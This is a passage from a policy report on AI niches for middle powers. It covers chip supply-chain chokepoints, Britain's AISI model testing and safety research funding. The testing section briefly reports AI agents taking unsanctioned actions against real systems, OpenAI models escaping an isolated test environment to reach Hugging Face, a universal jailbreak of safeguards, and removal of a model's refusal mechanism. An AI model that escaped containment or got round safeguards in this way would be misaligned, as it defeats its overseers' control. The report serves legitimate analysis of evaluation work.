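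AI also moves much faster than the data. Balland and colleagues and Rigby and colleagues both group patents into five-year periods, and the EU plans its regional spending seven years at a time. ChatGPT did not exist five years before Anthropic released Fable 5. The patent categories are too coarse as well. One of the largest in Rigby and colleagues' data is "electrical digital data processing", which would hide a new activity such as model evaluation.

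A government could get more timely figures from job changes, by checking where the people who now test AI models or design data centres used to work. If many came from cryptography or measurement science, that would be better evidence of proximity than patents from before the field existed. The government could repeat the check every year, which matters because staying close to old strengths is also risky. Lo Conte and colleagues cite research finding that regions with very closely related technologies adapted less well when a disruptive industry emerged.

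## Which chip-supply niches do middle powers hold, and can others enter?

Middle powers' strongest positions in AI are in chipmaking. Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI processors using Dutch machines, German mirrors and Japanese chemicals, and most of the memory used with these processors is South Korean. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes several layers of AI supply as monopolies or duopolies that buyers can't replace in the near term. The firms in these positions took decades to reach them, which protects established suppliers such as the Netherlands but makes entry difficult for a country starting now.

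### Who makes what

American companies design most AI processors. A foundry then prints the design, layer by layer, onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the cycle. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens in light. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto it, using a mask like a stencil. The factory washes away the soft resist, etches the material underneath, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly.

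In the table below, the foundry share comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and the memory share from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), both for the second quarter of 2026. The share for older lithography machines comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The Japanese shares are rough industry estimates.

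| Step | Main holder outside the United States and China | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Processor architecture | Arm (Britain) | Nearly all smartphones, and the general-purpose chips in Nvidia's latest AI systems |
| Research on future processes | imec (Belgium) | Shared laboratory for the leading chipmakers |
| Wafers and photoresist | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Over half of wafers, about 90% of advanced resist |
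| Coating machines and mask inspection | Tokyo Electron, Lasertec (Japan) | Nearly all of those made for the newest lithography |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All extreme ultraviolet machines, 98.7% of the previous generation |
| Mirrors and lasers for ASML | Zeiss, Trumpf (Germany) | Sole suppliers |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of foundry revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | 83% of revenue |
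| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Largest supplier for AI processors |

Estimates of TSMC's market share depend on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research puts it at 66 per cent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2024, rising to 73 per cent in 2026. IDC (2026) expects 44 per cent because it uses a wider market that includes companies making non-memory chips for themselves. But those companies would be of little use to Nvidia if it needed another manufacturer. IDC also reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS, its method of packaging processors with memory, to 125,000 wafers a month.

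South Korea's position is stronger than that of either of its two memory companies. SK Hynix's share of HBM fell from 64 to 50 per cent in the year to mid-2026, but Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 per cent, so the country's share grew from 79 to 83 per cent. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the lead is uncertain. Having two strong producers protects South Korea when one has trouble with a new product, as SK Hynix did with the latest generation of HBM.

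Belgium and Britain have weaker positions. The Flemish government founded imec in Leuven in 1984, and competing chipmakers share the cost of research there years before they need the results. Imec makes no chips for sale, so it doesn't compete with them. But chip factories could keep running if it closed for a month. Arm's designs are harder to avoid, but the British government has limited control over the company. SoftBank of Japan bought Arm in 2016 and still owns most of it, and its shares trade in New York. Nvidia tried to buy Arm in 2020 but gave up in 2022 after competition authorities in Europe and the United States objected.

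### How extreme ultraviolet lithography works

The smallest feature a machine can print in a single exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. In practice k is about 0.3.

The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The best of them, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35, which lets them print features as small as about 43 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and, at the usual aperture of 0.33, can print features as small as about 12 nm. ASML's newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and can print features as small as about 7 nm.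 Chipmakers' labels, such as "5 nm" or "2 nm", name generations of chips and no longer match the size of anything on them.

A factory with only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. But each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

To produce EUV light, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to heat it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, when it emits the light. According to Dylan, the source has more than 450,000 components, and only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, using lasers from Trumpf.

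Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss coats each mirror with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon a few nanometres thick, but even these mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light. After eleven reflections, 0.7^11 or about 2 per cent is left to expose the wafer, so the source must be powerful, at 500 watts or more in current machines. The mirrors must also be so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high.

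A rival would have to solve all of these problems together. Good mirrors are useless with a weak light source, and a strong source soon ruins the mirrors if tin settles on them. The machine must also run day and night in a customer's factory. ASML's engineers work alongside its machines and learn some jobs only by doing them, so someone who stole the drawings would still lack that skill. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle.

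### How ASML became the only supplier

The Dutch economics ministry helped set up ASML in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips, whose research laboratory had worked on lithography for years, and ASM International, which made other chip equipment. Government subsidies paid for around half of ASML's research in the early years. ASML therefore built on a local strength, as advocates of smart specialisation would recommend, but it began as a small competitor to Japan's Nikon and Canon.

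Much of the early work on EUV took place in American national laboratories. In 1996 Congress cut the funding, and Intel kept the research going with a consortium of companies, the EUV LLC. ASML and Zeiss formed a European consortium in 1998, and the two groups merged the following year. Intel wanted more than one possible supplier. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, while ASML received a licence to make the machines.

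The leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, was also in the consortium and had its own licence. ASML bought it in 2001, after a US national security review, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

It then needed almost two more decades to turn the patents into a product. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and contributed €1.4 billion to its research, because all three wanted the machines. ASML bought Cymer the next year to speed up work on the light source. Chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV only in 2019. Dylan reports estimates that development cost tens of billions of dollars in total.

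Public money and local skills made ASML possible, but its monopoly also depended on American science, US political decisions that excluded rivals, and customers willing to pay for its research. Another government that copies the subsidies still can't make the United States exclude its strongest competitors.

### What the AI boom has earned

ASML had sales of €28.3 billion in 2024. In 2025, it reported sales of €32.7 billion and a net profit of €9.6 billion (ASML, 2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company now expects sales of €44–45 billion for 2026, and that its third-quarter profit was €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

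ASML can't build machines fast enough to meet demand. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines this year. It plans to raise capacity for each by 30 per cent in 2027 and may add another 30 per cent in 2028, which would bring EUV capacity to about 110 machines. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that even this won't be enough. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Dylan thinks ASML could charge much more than it does.

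TSMC's revenue was about $122 billion in 2025, and Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8 per cent that year. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took in $40.2 billion.

South Korea has gained even more suddenly. Its chip exports were about $173 billion in all of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Samsung and SK Hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and the basis of HBM, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Bernstein estimates that HBM made up only about an eighth of that. Most of the sales were of ordinary memory, which the two companies have made for decades. Data centres needed so much of it that prices soared.

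TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and their American rival Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. But a company can be hard to replace and still earn much less. Arm's revenue was about $4 billion in the year to March 2025, roughly 3 per cent of TSMC's for 2025.

### Can newcomers get in?

Japan is making the most ambitious attempt to enter a new niche. Eight large companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido by 2027. In July 2025, Rapidus produced its first working 2 nm transistors on a prototype line. Later that year, the government planned to bring its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) by the 2027 financial year.

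Rapidus made a few working transistors quickly, but that is a long way from making thousands of wafers a month with few faulty chips. Japan has excellent suppliers of chemicals and equipment, so a new factory would have much of what it needs close by. However, Japan lacked recent experience of running one, because its manufacturers had stopped at about 40 nm, several generations behind. Rapidus licensed its process from IBM, which had given up its chip factories in 2015, so nobody had used the process in volume. By contrast, Taiwan's engineers started in 1976 with an already old process that its American owner knew how to run.

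Rapidus also has to win customers from companies with a head start. The *McClean Report May 2026* (TechInsights, 2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Yet Samsung, despite decades of manufacturing experience, had only 5.9 per cent of foundry revenue in the following quarter. Technology alone hasn't been enough to take business from TSMC, because customers also want reliable output and are reluctant to redesign their chips for another factory.

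Japan got quicker results by inviting TSMC in. With a subsidy of up to ¥476 billion, TSMC built a factory in Kumamoto in under two years and started volume production at the end of 2024. The factory makes older chips and TSMC owns the know-how, but Japanese suppliers have a large new customer and local engineers are learning the work. For most countries, attracting an established chipmaker is a better use of money than building a national foundry, though it gives them less control.

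India set aside about $10 billion for chips in December 2021 and offered to pay half the cost of approved projects. A planned $19.5 billion venture between the mining company Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn collapsed in 2023. In February 2024 the government approved an $11 billion factory by the Indian conglomerate Tata and Taiwan's PSMC to make chips on 28 nm and older processes. PSMC is the world's tenth-largest foundry, but its quarterly revenue of $432 million is about 1 per cent of TSMC's. The factory could supply India's carmakers and make some of the supporting chips used alongside an AI processor, but not the processor itself.

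Packaging has been quicker. CG Semi won approval on the same day as Tata and opened a pilot packaging line 18 months later, in August 2025. The line does ordinary packaging, which many countries can do, not the kind that joins processors to HBM. India is much closer to the frontier in design, with a fifth of the world's chip designers (Yadav and Advani, *Beyond ASML*, 2026). Many of them work for foreign companies, so the obvious next step would be to help some start their own.

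Yadav and Advani want Japan, South Korea, the UAE and India to build a rival to ASML's EUV machines together. Japan would bring its materials, South Korea its factories for testing, the UAE its money and India its engineers. None of these strengths covers the hardest parts of the machine, the mirrors and the light source. The proposal also leaves out Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese companies that know the most about lithography, although neither got an EUV machine to market. ASML spends almost €5 billion a year on research and keeps improving, so a coalition that took 15 years to match today's machine would still be behind.

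By the measures of Balland and colleagues, this would be a casino bet, because the field is complex and not closely related to what the partners do now. Yadav and Advani themselves write that supporting components such as chemicals, masks and protective films are "the most realistic entry points" for middle powers.

South Korea has shown that this route can work. In 2019, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of photoresist and two other chip materials. The South Korean company Dongjin Semichem, which already made older types of resist, developed one for EUV that passed Samsung's tests at the end of 2021. Dongjin had a related product, a large customer nearby and a strong reason to hurry. A few other countries have all three, but a country without chip factories lacks the nearby customer.

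### What could displace the incumbents?

China is the most determined challenger because export controls stop it from buying EUV machines. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines and was due to deliver the first ones to three Chinese chipmakers that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell more than 7 per cent in a day.

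*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) puts the target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, so "mass production" may be an overstatement, and the forecast could still turn out right about commercial scale. But China's progress matters for ASML because China accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion DUV sales in 2024. ASML can lose much of that business long before China has a machine that other countries would buy.

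A Chinese EUV machine is further off. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source in October 2026 and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), so an exposure would take more than thirty times as long as with a 500-watt source. The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, notes that a South Korean company has also printed a pattern with its own EUV source, which means little for commercial production. After the surprise over DUV, ten years looks like a cautious estimate, but the light source alone still needs a lot of work.

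China's CXMT is already competing in memory, where its share of DRAM revenue rose from 4 per cent in mid-2025 to 10 per cent a year later. Its share slipped to 9 per cent in the next quarter, and Counterpoint expects it to stay under pressure as rivals ship more expensive HBM, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). South Korea's lead is therefore much safer in HBM than in ordinary memory, which currently earns the country more.

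A different way of printing chips could make EUV unnecessary. Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly. The American start-up Substrate announced in October 2025 that it had raised $100 million to develop X-ray lithography. A Chinese start-up plans to use ultra-thin materials to make chips comparable to today's 5 nm generation by 2029, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026). None of these methods has reached large-scale production of advanced processors. EUV took about twenty years to go from consortium to factory, so ASML would probably have some warning.

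American pressure threatens Taiwan more than it threatens TSMC. By March 2025 TSMC had promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and in January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan, but each factory in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on the island, even though TSMC earns the profits in both places. In 2025 Washington also bought about a tenth of Intel, TSMC's main American rival.

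The Dutch government also worries about losing production. Through Project Beethoven, it is spending €2.51 billion on infrastructure and education around Eindhoven to persuade ASML to expand there. ASML, which holds a monopoly, had complained about tighter immigration rules and taxes and threatened to expand elsewhere.

A fall in AI spending would hurt all these companies at once, and probably memory makers the most. Global DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4 per cent. If prices returned to their earlier level, about three-quarters of the revenue would disappear.

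Long-term contracts offer some protection. TrendForce says they cover about half of purchases, although it mentions price ceilings, which protect buyers. Counterpoint expects prices to stay high in 2027 because most of the new factories won't open until 2028. By then South Korea will have much more capacity and will depend on the data-centre boom having lasted.

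## Can testing AI models be a national speciality?

Starting to test AI models costs far less than starting to make chips. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and within a year its staff were testing leading American models before release. They needed servers and skilled people, but no factory or frontier compute. They also needed the consent of American companies, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to withhold new models from the institute.

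### How an evaluation works

AISI's cyber tests are a good example of what evaluators do and what they need at each step.

1. They choose a risk and turn it into a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether a model could break into a company's network without human help. This takes people who know how real attackers work, so AISI consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Nobody needs a model or much computing power yet.
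2. They build tasks. AISI has narrow tasks, which test single skills at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.
3. They give the model tools, because a chatbot can't attack anything by itself. A surrounding program lets it type commands, read the results and try again until it succeeds or uses up its allowance of tokens. Models on public sale refuse many hacking requests, so testers who want to measure ability need a version without those safeguards. For a closed model, only the developer can supply one.
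4. They score several attempts, since a model rarely behaves the same way twice. The score may be the share of attempts that succeed or the average step the model reaches. Most of the computing happens here, and all of it is inference.
5. They compare the result with human experts. A common measure, which METR also uses, is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can manage. Evaluators have to time experts on the tasks or get good estimates from them.

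The computing needed for testing is cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65. Testers don't need the developer's permission to test open-weight models, but they have to get the hardware, which would cost about $6 million for Kimi K3.

Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026 AISI and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. In one of the developers' cases, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the models. They add that any organisation can practise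 containing AI on its own computers without owning a frontier model, so a middle power can learn this part of testing by itself.

### What Britain has built

AISI started with £100 million of public money. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That annual budget would cover only about two days of Anthropic's rent for the Colossus cluster, but it still makes AISI the world's best-funded government AI body, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

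Britain could build on the AI researchers DeepMind had drawn to London and the experienced hackers in its intelligence agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, a few per cent of what Leicht expects a new frontier company to pay senior researchers. It can offer early access to unreleased models and a chance to be heard in government, which some people value more than the money. But a lab could easily afford to hire AISI’s twenty best people, and Britain would struggle to replace them.

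AISI's testing has changed what companies sell. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described their responses to such findings. After AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways to misuse its products, OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its filters. British and American government testers found a "universal jailbreak" for Anthropic's safeguards, a single method that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. These accounts come from the companies, which are free to leave out any findings they ignored.

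Testers also miss flaws. Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards within days of its launch, although AISI had helped to test them. A test can prove that a safeguard fails, but a clean result only means that the testers didn't find a way around it in the time they had.

AISI's closeness to the companies could also make it less willing to criticise them. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*. AISI has still published unwelcome conclusions. In November it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns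 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### The Kimi K3 assessment

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, with results from two tests of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, and nobody can recall them once they are public.

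ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

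The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest closed models.

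One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The range is also easier to attack than a real network, because it has no active defenders, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and its designers deliberately left a way in. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So in the versions available to the public, the Chinese model may have been more helpful to a criminal than the American ones.

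The assessment came out the week American companies were lobbying over possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. It showed officials how far Kimi K3 was behind the best models. But the United States could have produced such an assessment without Britain, since CAISI had assessed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on its own.

### How long does a test stay useful?

The Last Ones was useful for only a few months as a way to rank frontier models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version of Mythos then cleared all of AISI's cyberattack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI responded by building harder ranges.

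The hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger defences. AISI's staff planned it around likely threats, reviewed its security and planted no way in, so a model had to find one they didn't know about. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which suggests a true success rate of at least 74 per cent. The median run cost $168.

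AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

AISI had also underestimated how quickly models would improve. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on cyber tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the next models beat even the faster trend. A test ten times as long as the best model can handle would last about 27 months before models caught up if time horizons doubled every eight months, but only about 16 months if they doubled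 every 4.7.

Irregular, a private company founded in Israel, uses a different test design that may last longer, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved only 30 per cent of the "Medium" challenges, so people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which challenges a model will solve.

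Testing is an unusual niche because tests age so quickly. ASML's knowledge of EUV took decades to build and is still valuable, but a cyber range may be out of date within a year. A newcomer therefore doesn't have to catch up on old tests, but it needs people who can keep inventing new ones.

### How many countries can be world class?

Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The EU's AI Office has taken on similar work. These bodies do quite different things.

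| Body | Where it sits | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Legal powers over developers |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | Government testing in the frontier companies' home country |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government IT agency | Testing guides, coordination between ministries |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Joint tests in many languages |
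| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | State electronics research institute | Testing close to a large domestic industry |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Research funding, from a budget of C$50 million over five years |

Of these bodies, only the AI Office can punish a developer. It can demand information, test a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, that is nearly $2 billion. But the AI Office relies on outside contractors for much of the technical work, and put about €9 million of it out to tender in 2025. AISI has strong testers but no legal powers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

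There probably isn't room for many institutes like AISI. Designing a range takes a lot of skilled work, but testing another model on it costs very little. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. A second country that builds a similar range pays most of the cost again and may learn little new. Developers also have limited time before a launch and won't want a dozen governments testing their models.

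Some duplication is still worthwhile, because testers make mistakes like the setup error in Zero Energy and governments may not trust a single foreign institute. Two or three institutes with broad testing programmes outside the United States would provide that check. Other countries would do better to test what the leading institutes neglect. Singapore's work on languages is a good example, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Telugu, and testers in London would struggle to notice.

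Private evaluators compete with government ones. They include METR, a Californian non-profit, and Apollo Research in London, which tests whether models deceive their users. They can pay more than a government and hire faster, but they also need AI companies' consent to test their models, and a company can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

### Who will pay for testing?

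AISI tests models for free, at British taxpayers' expense. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and in return they get experts trying to break them and some credibility. This may be a good use of public money, but it earns no export income.

Legal duties to test models could create paying customers for evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. No other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires this of any general-purpose model developer. Developers can run many of these tests themselves, but the code of practice that accompanies the act also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is a good reason to have more qualified evaluators.

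Illinois goes further on independence with a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first in an American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will probably spend much of their time checking records and interviewing staff to see whether a company keeps its promises. This work is closer to accountancy than to hacking, so large American audit firms would be strong competitors for it.

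There are also few customers. If ten frontier developers each paid $5 million a year for outside testing and audits, the whole market would be worth $50 million a year, a little over half of AISI's budget. TSMC takes in that much in about three hours. Testing frontier models may give a country knowledge and influence, but it won't give Britain an industry on the scale of Taiwan's chipmaking.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of a global market worth up to $276 billion by 2030, but these cover a much wider range of work, such as checking a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool. They write that the organisations around AISI have created 12,500 British jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks the industry could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. But the jobs figure comes from a government study published in November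 2024, when AISI was a year old, and includes hundreds of companies that mostly do other work, so AISI can't have created most of those jobs. The industry would also have to grow by about 65 per cent a year to get from £1 billion to £20 billion in six years.

Britain's best chance of exporting is in the tools and standards that other testers use. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, have adopted Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to make Inspect the industry standard and to help set requirements for testing in sensitive sectors. Britain's national accreditation service would then certify firms that meet those requirements. British firms would have staff who already know the software, and a certificate could help them win private contracts.

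Testing AI models could become a national speciality, but free software is easy to copy and adapt, and a British certificate is worth little abroad unless foreign regulators accept it. Successful firms may also be sold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list Faculty AI among the British industry's strengths, but Accenture, a consulting company whose shares trade in New York, agreed to buy it in January 2026.

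### Did testing protect Britain's access?

Britain's testing work did not protect its access in June 2026, when British users lost Fable along with everyone else. AISI had done its work for Anthropic, but the US Commerce Department made the decision, and Commerce has its own testers at CAISI. Anthropic valued the British work most but could not exempt Britain. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July, American officials were dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

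The restrictions reached AISI in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the government had the right to ask "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

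The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration reversed the request in October. That was 17 days after the request became public, and within two months AISI had published its results on OpenAI's newest models. The reversal is some evidence that American officials or companies find British testing useful, but it doesn't show that they need it. The White House gave Reuters no explanation.

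Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test any model before its developer sells it in Britain. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate beyond goodwill. But a developer could respond by launching in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all, and a British law can't release a company from an American order. The EU could make such a demand more credibly because its market is several times larger.

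AISI's access to open-weight models is much more secure than its early access to closed ones, and testing them is becoming more valuable as they catch up with the frontier. AISI found that they lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If AISI lost its early access again, it could still warn British hospitals and banks what attackers can do with freely available models, but not months in advance.

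## Can safety research be a national speciality?

Safety research aims to explain why AI models act as they do and to make them behave as intended. A test can show that a model lies to its users, but not why it lies or how to stop it. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for this research, alignment and control. Alignment means designing models that don't attempt dangerous actions, and control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

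Safety research could be a good niche for a middle power because much of it needs no frontier compute and a lot of it needs no permission from an American company. But AI agents are starting to do some of it cheaply, and if a country publishes its results, most of the benefit goes to others.

### What safety researchers need

| Branch | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Modelling how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences | Specialists, with little computing |
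| Experiments on small models | Training a model with two billion parameters to stop flattering users | An open-weight model and one good processor |
| Interpretability | Finding the internal activity that makes a model refuse a request | The model's weights, plus more hardware for bigger models |
| Work on frontier models | Correcting an unfinished version of Claude before release | A developer's consent and computers |

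Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one pattern of internal activity largely controls whether an open-weight chat model refuses harmful requests. When they removed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing. Researchers can't do this work through a website, because they have to read and change numbers inside the model. With open weights, they can do it in any country that has the hardware to run the model.

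A middle power can therefore work in the first three branches by itself. The main doubt is whether findings from small or older models still hold for the newest ones.

### What have governments paid for?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The 60 grants averaged about £450,000, and the fund also offers cloud computing. Many winners work in mathematics, economics or cognitive science, fields that suit countries with strong universities and few chips.

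The fund's future is less certain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million to cover both testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

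Canada's national strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million to expand its AI Safety Institute, though Counsel Public Affairs traces that money to the 2024 budget. Canada's larger investment is in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). LawZero will open a Berlin office and build computing capacity with two Canadian data-centre companies (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). It had roughly 30 staff early in the year (The Gentle Light, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*), so it will have to grow quickly to spend the money well.

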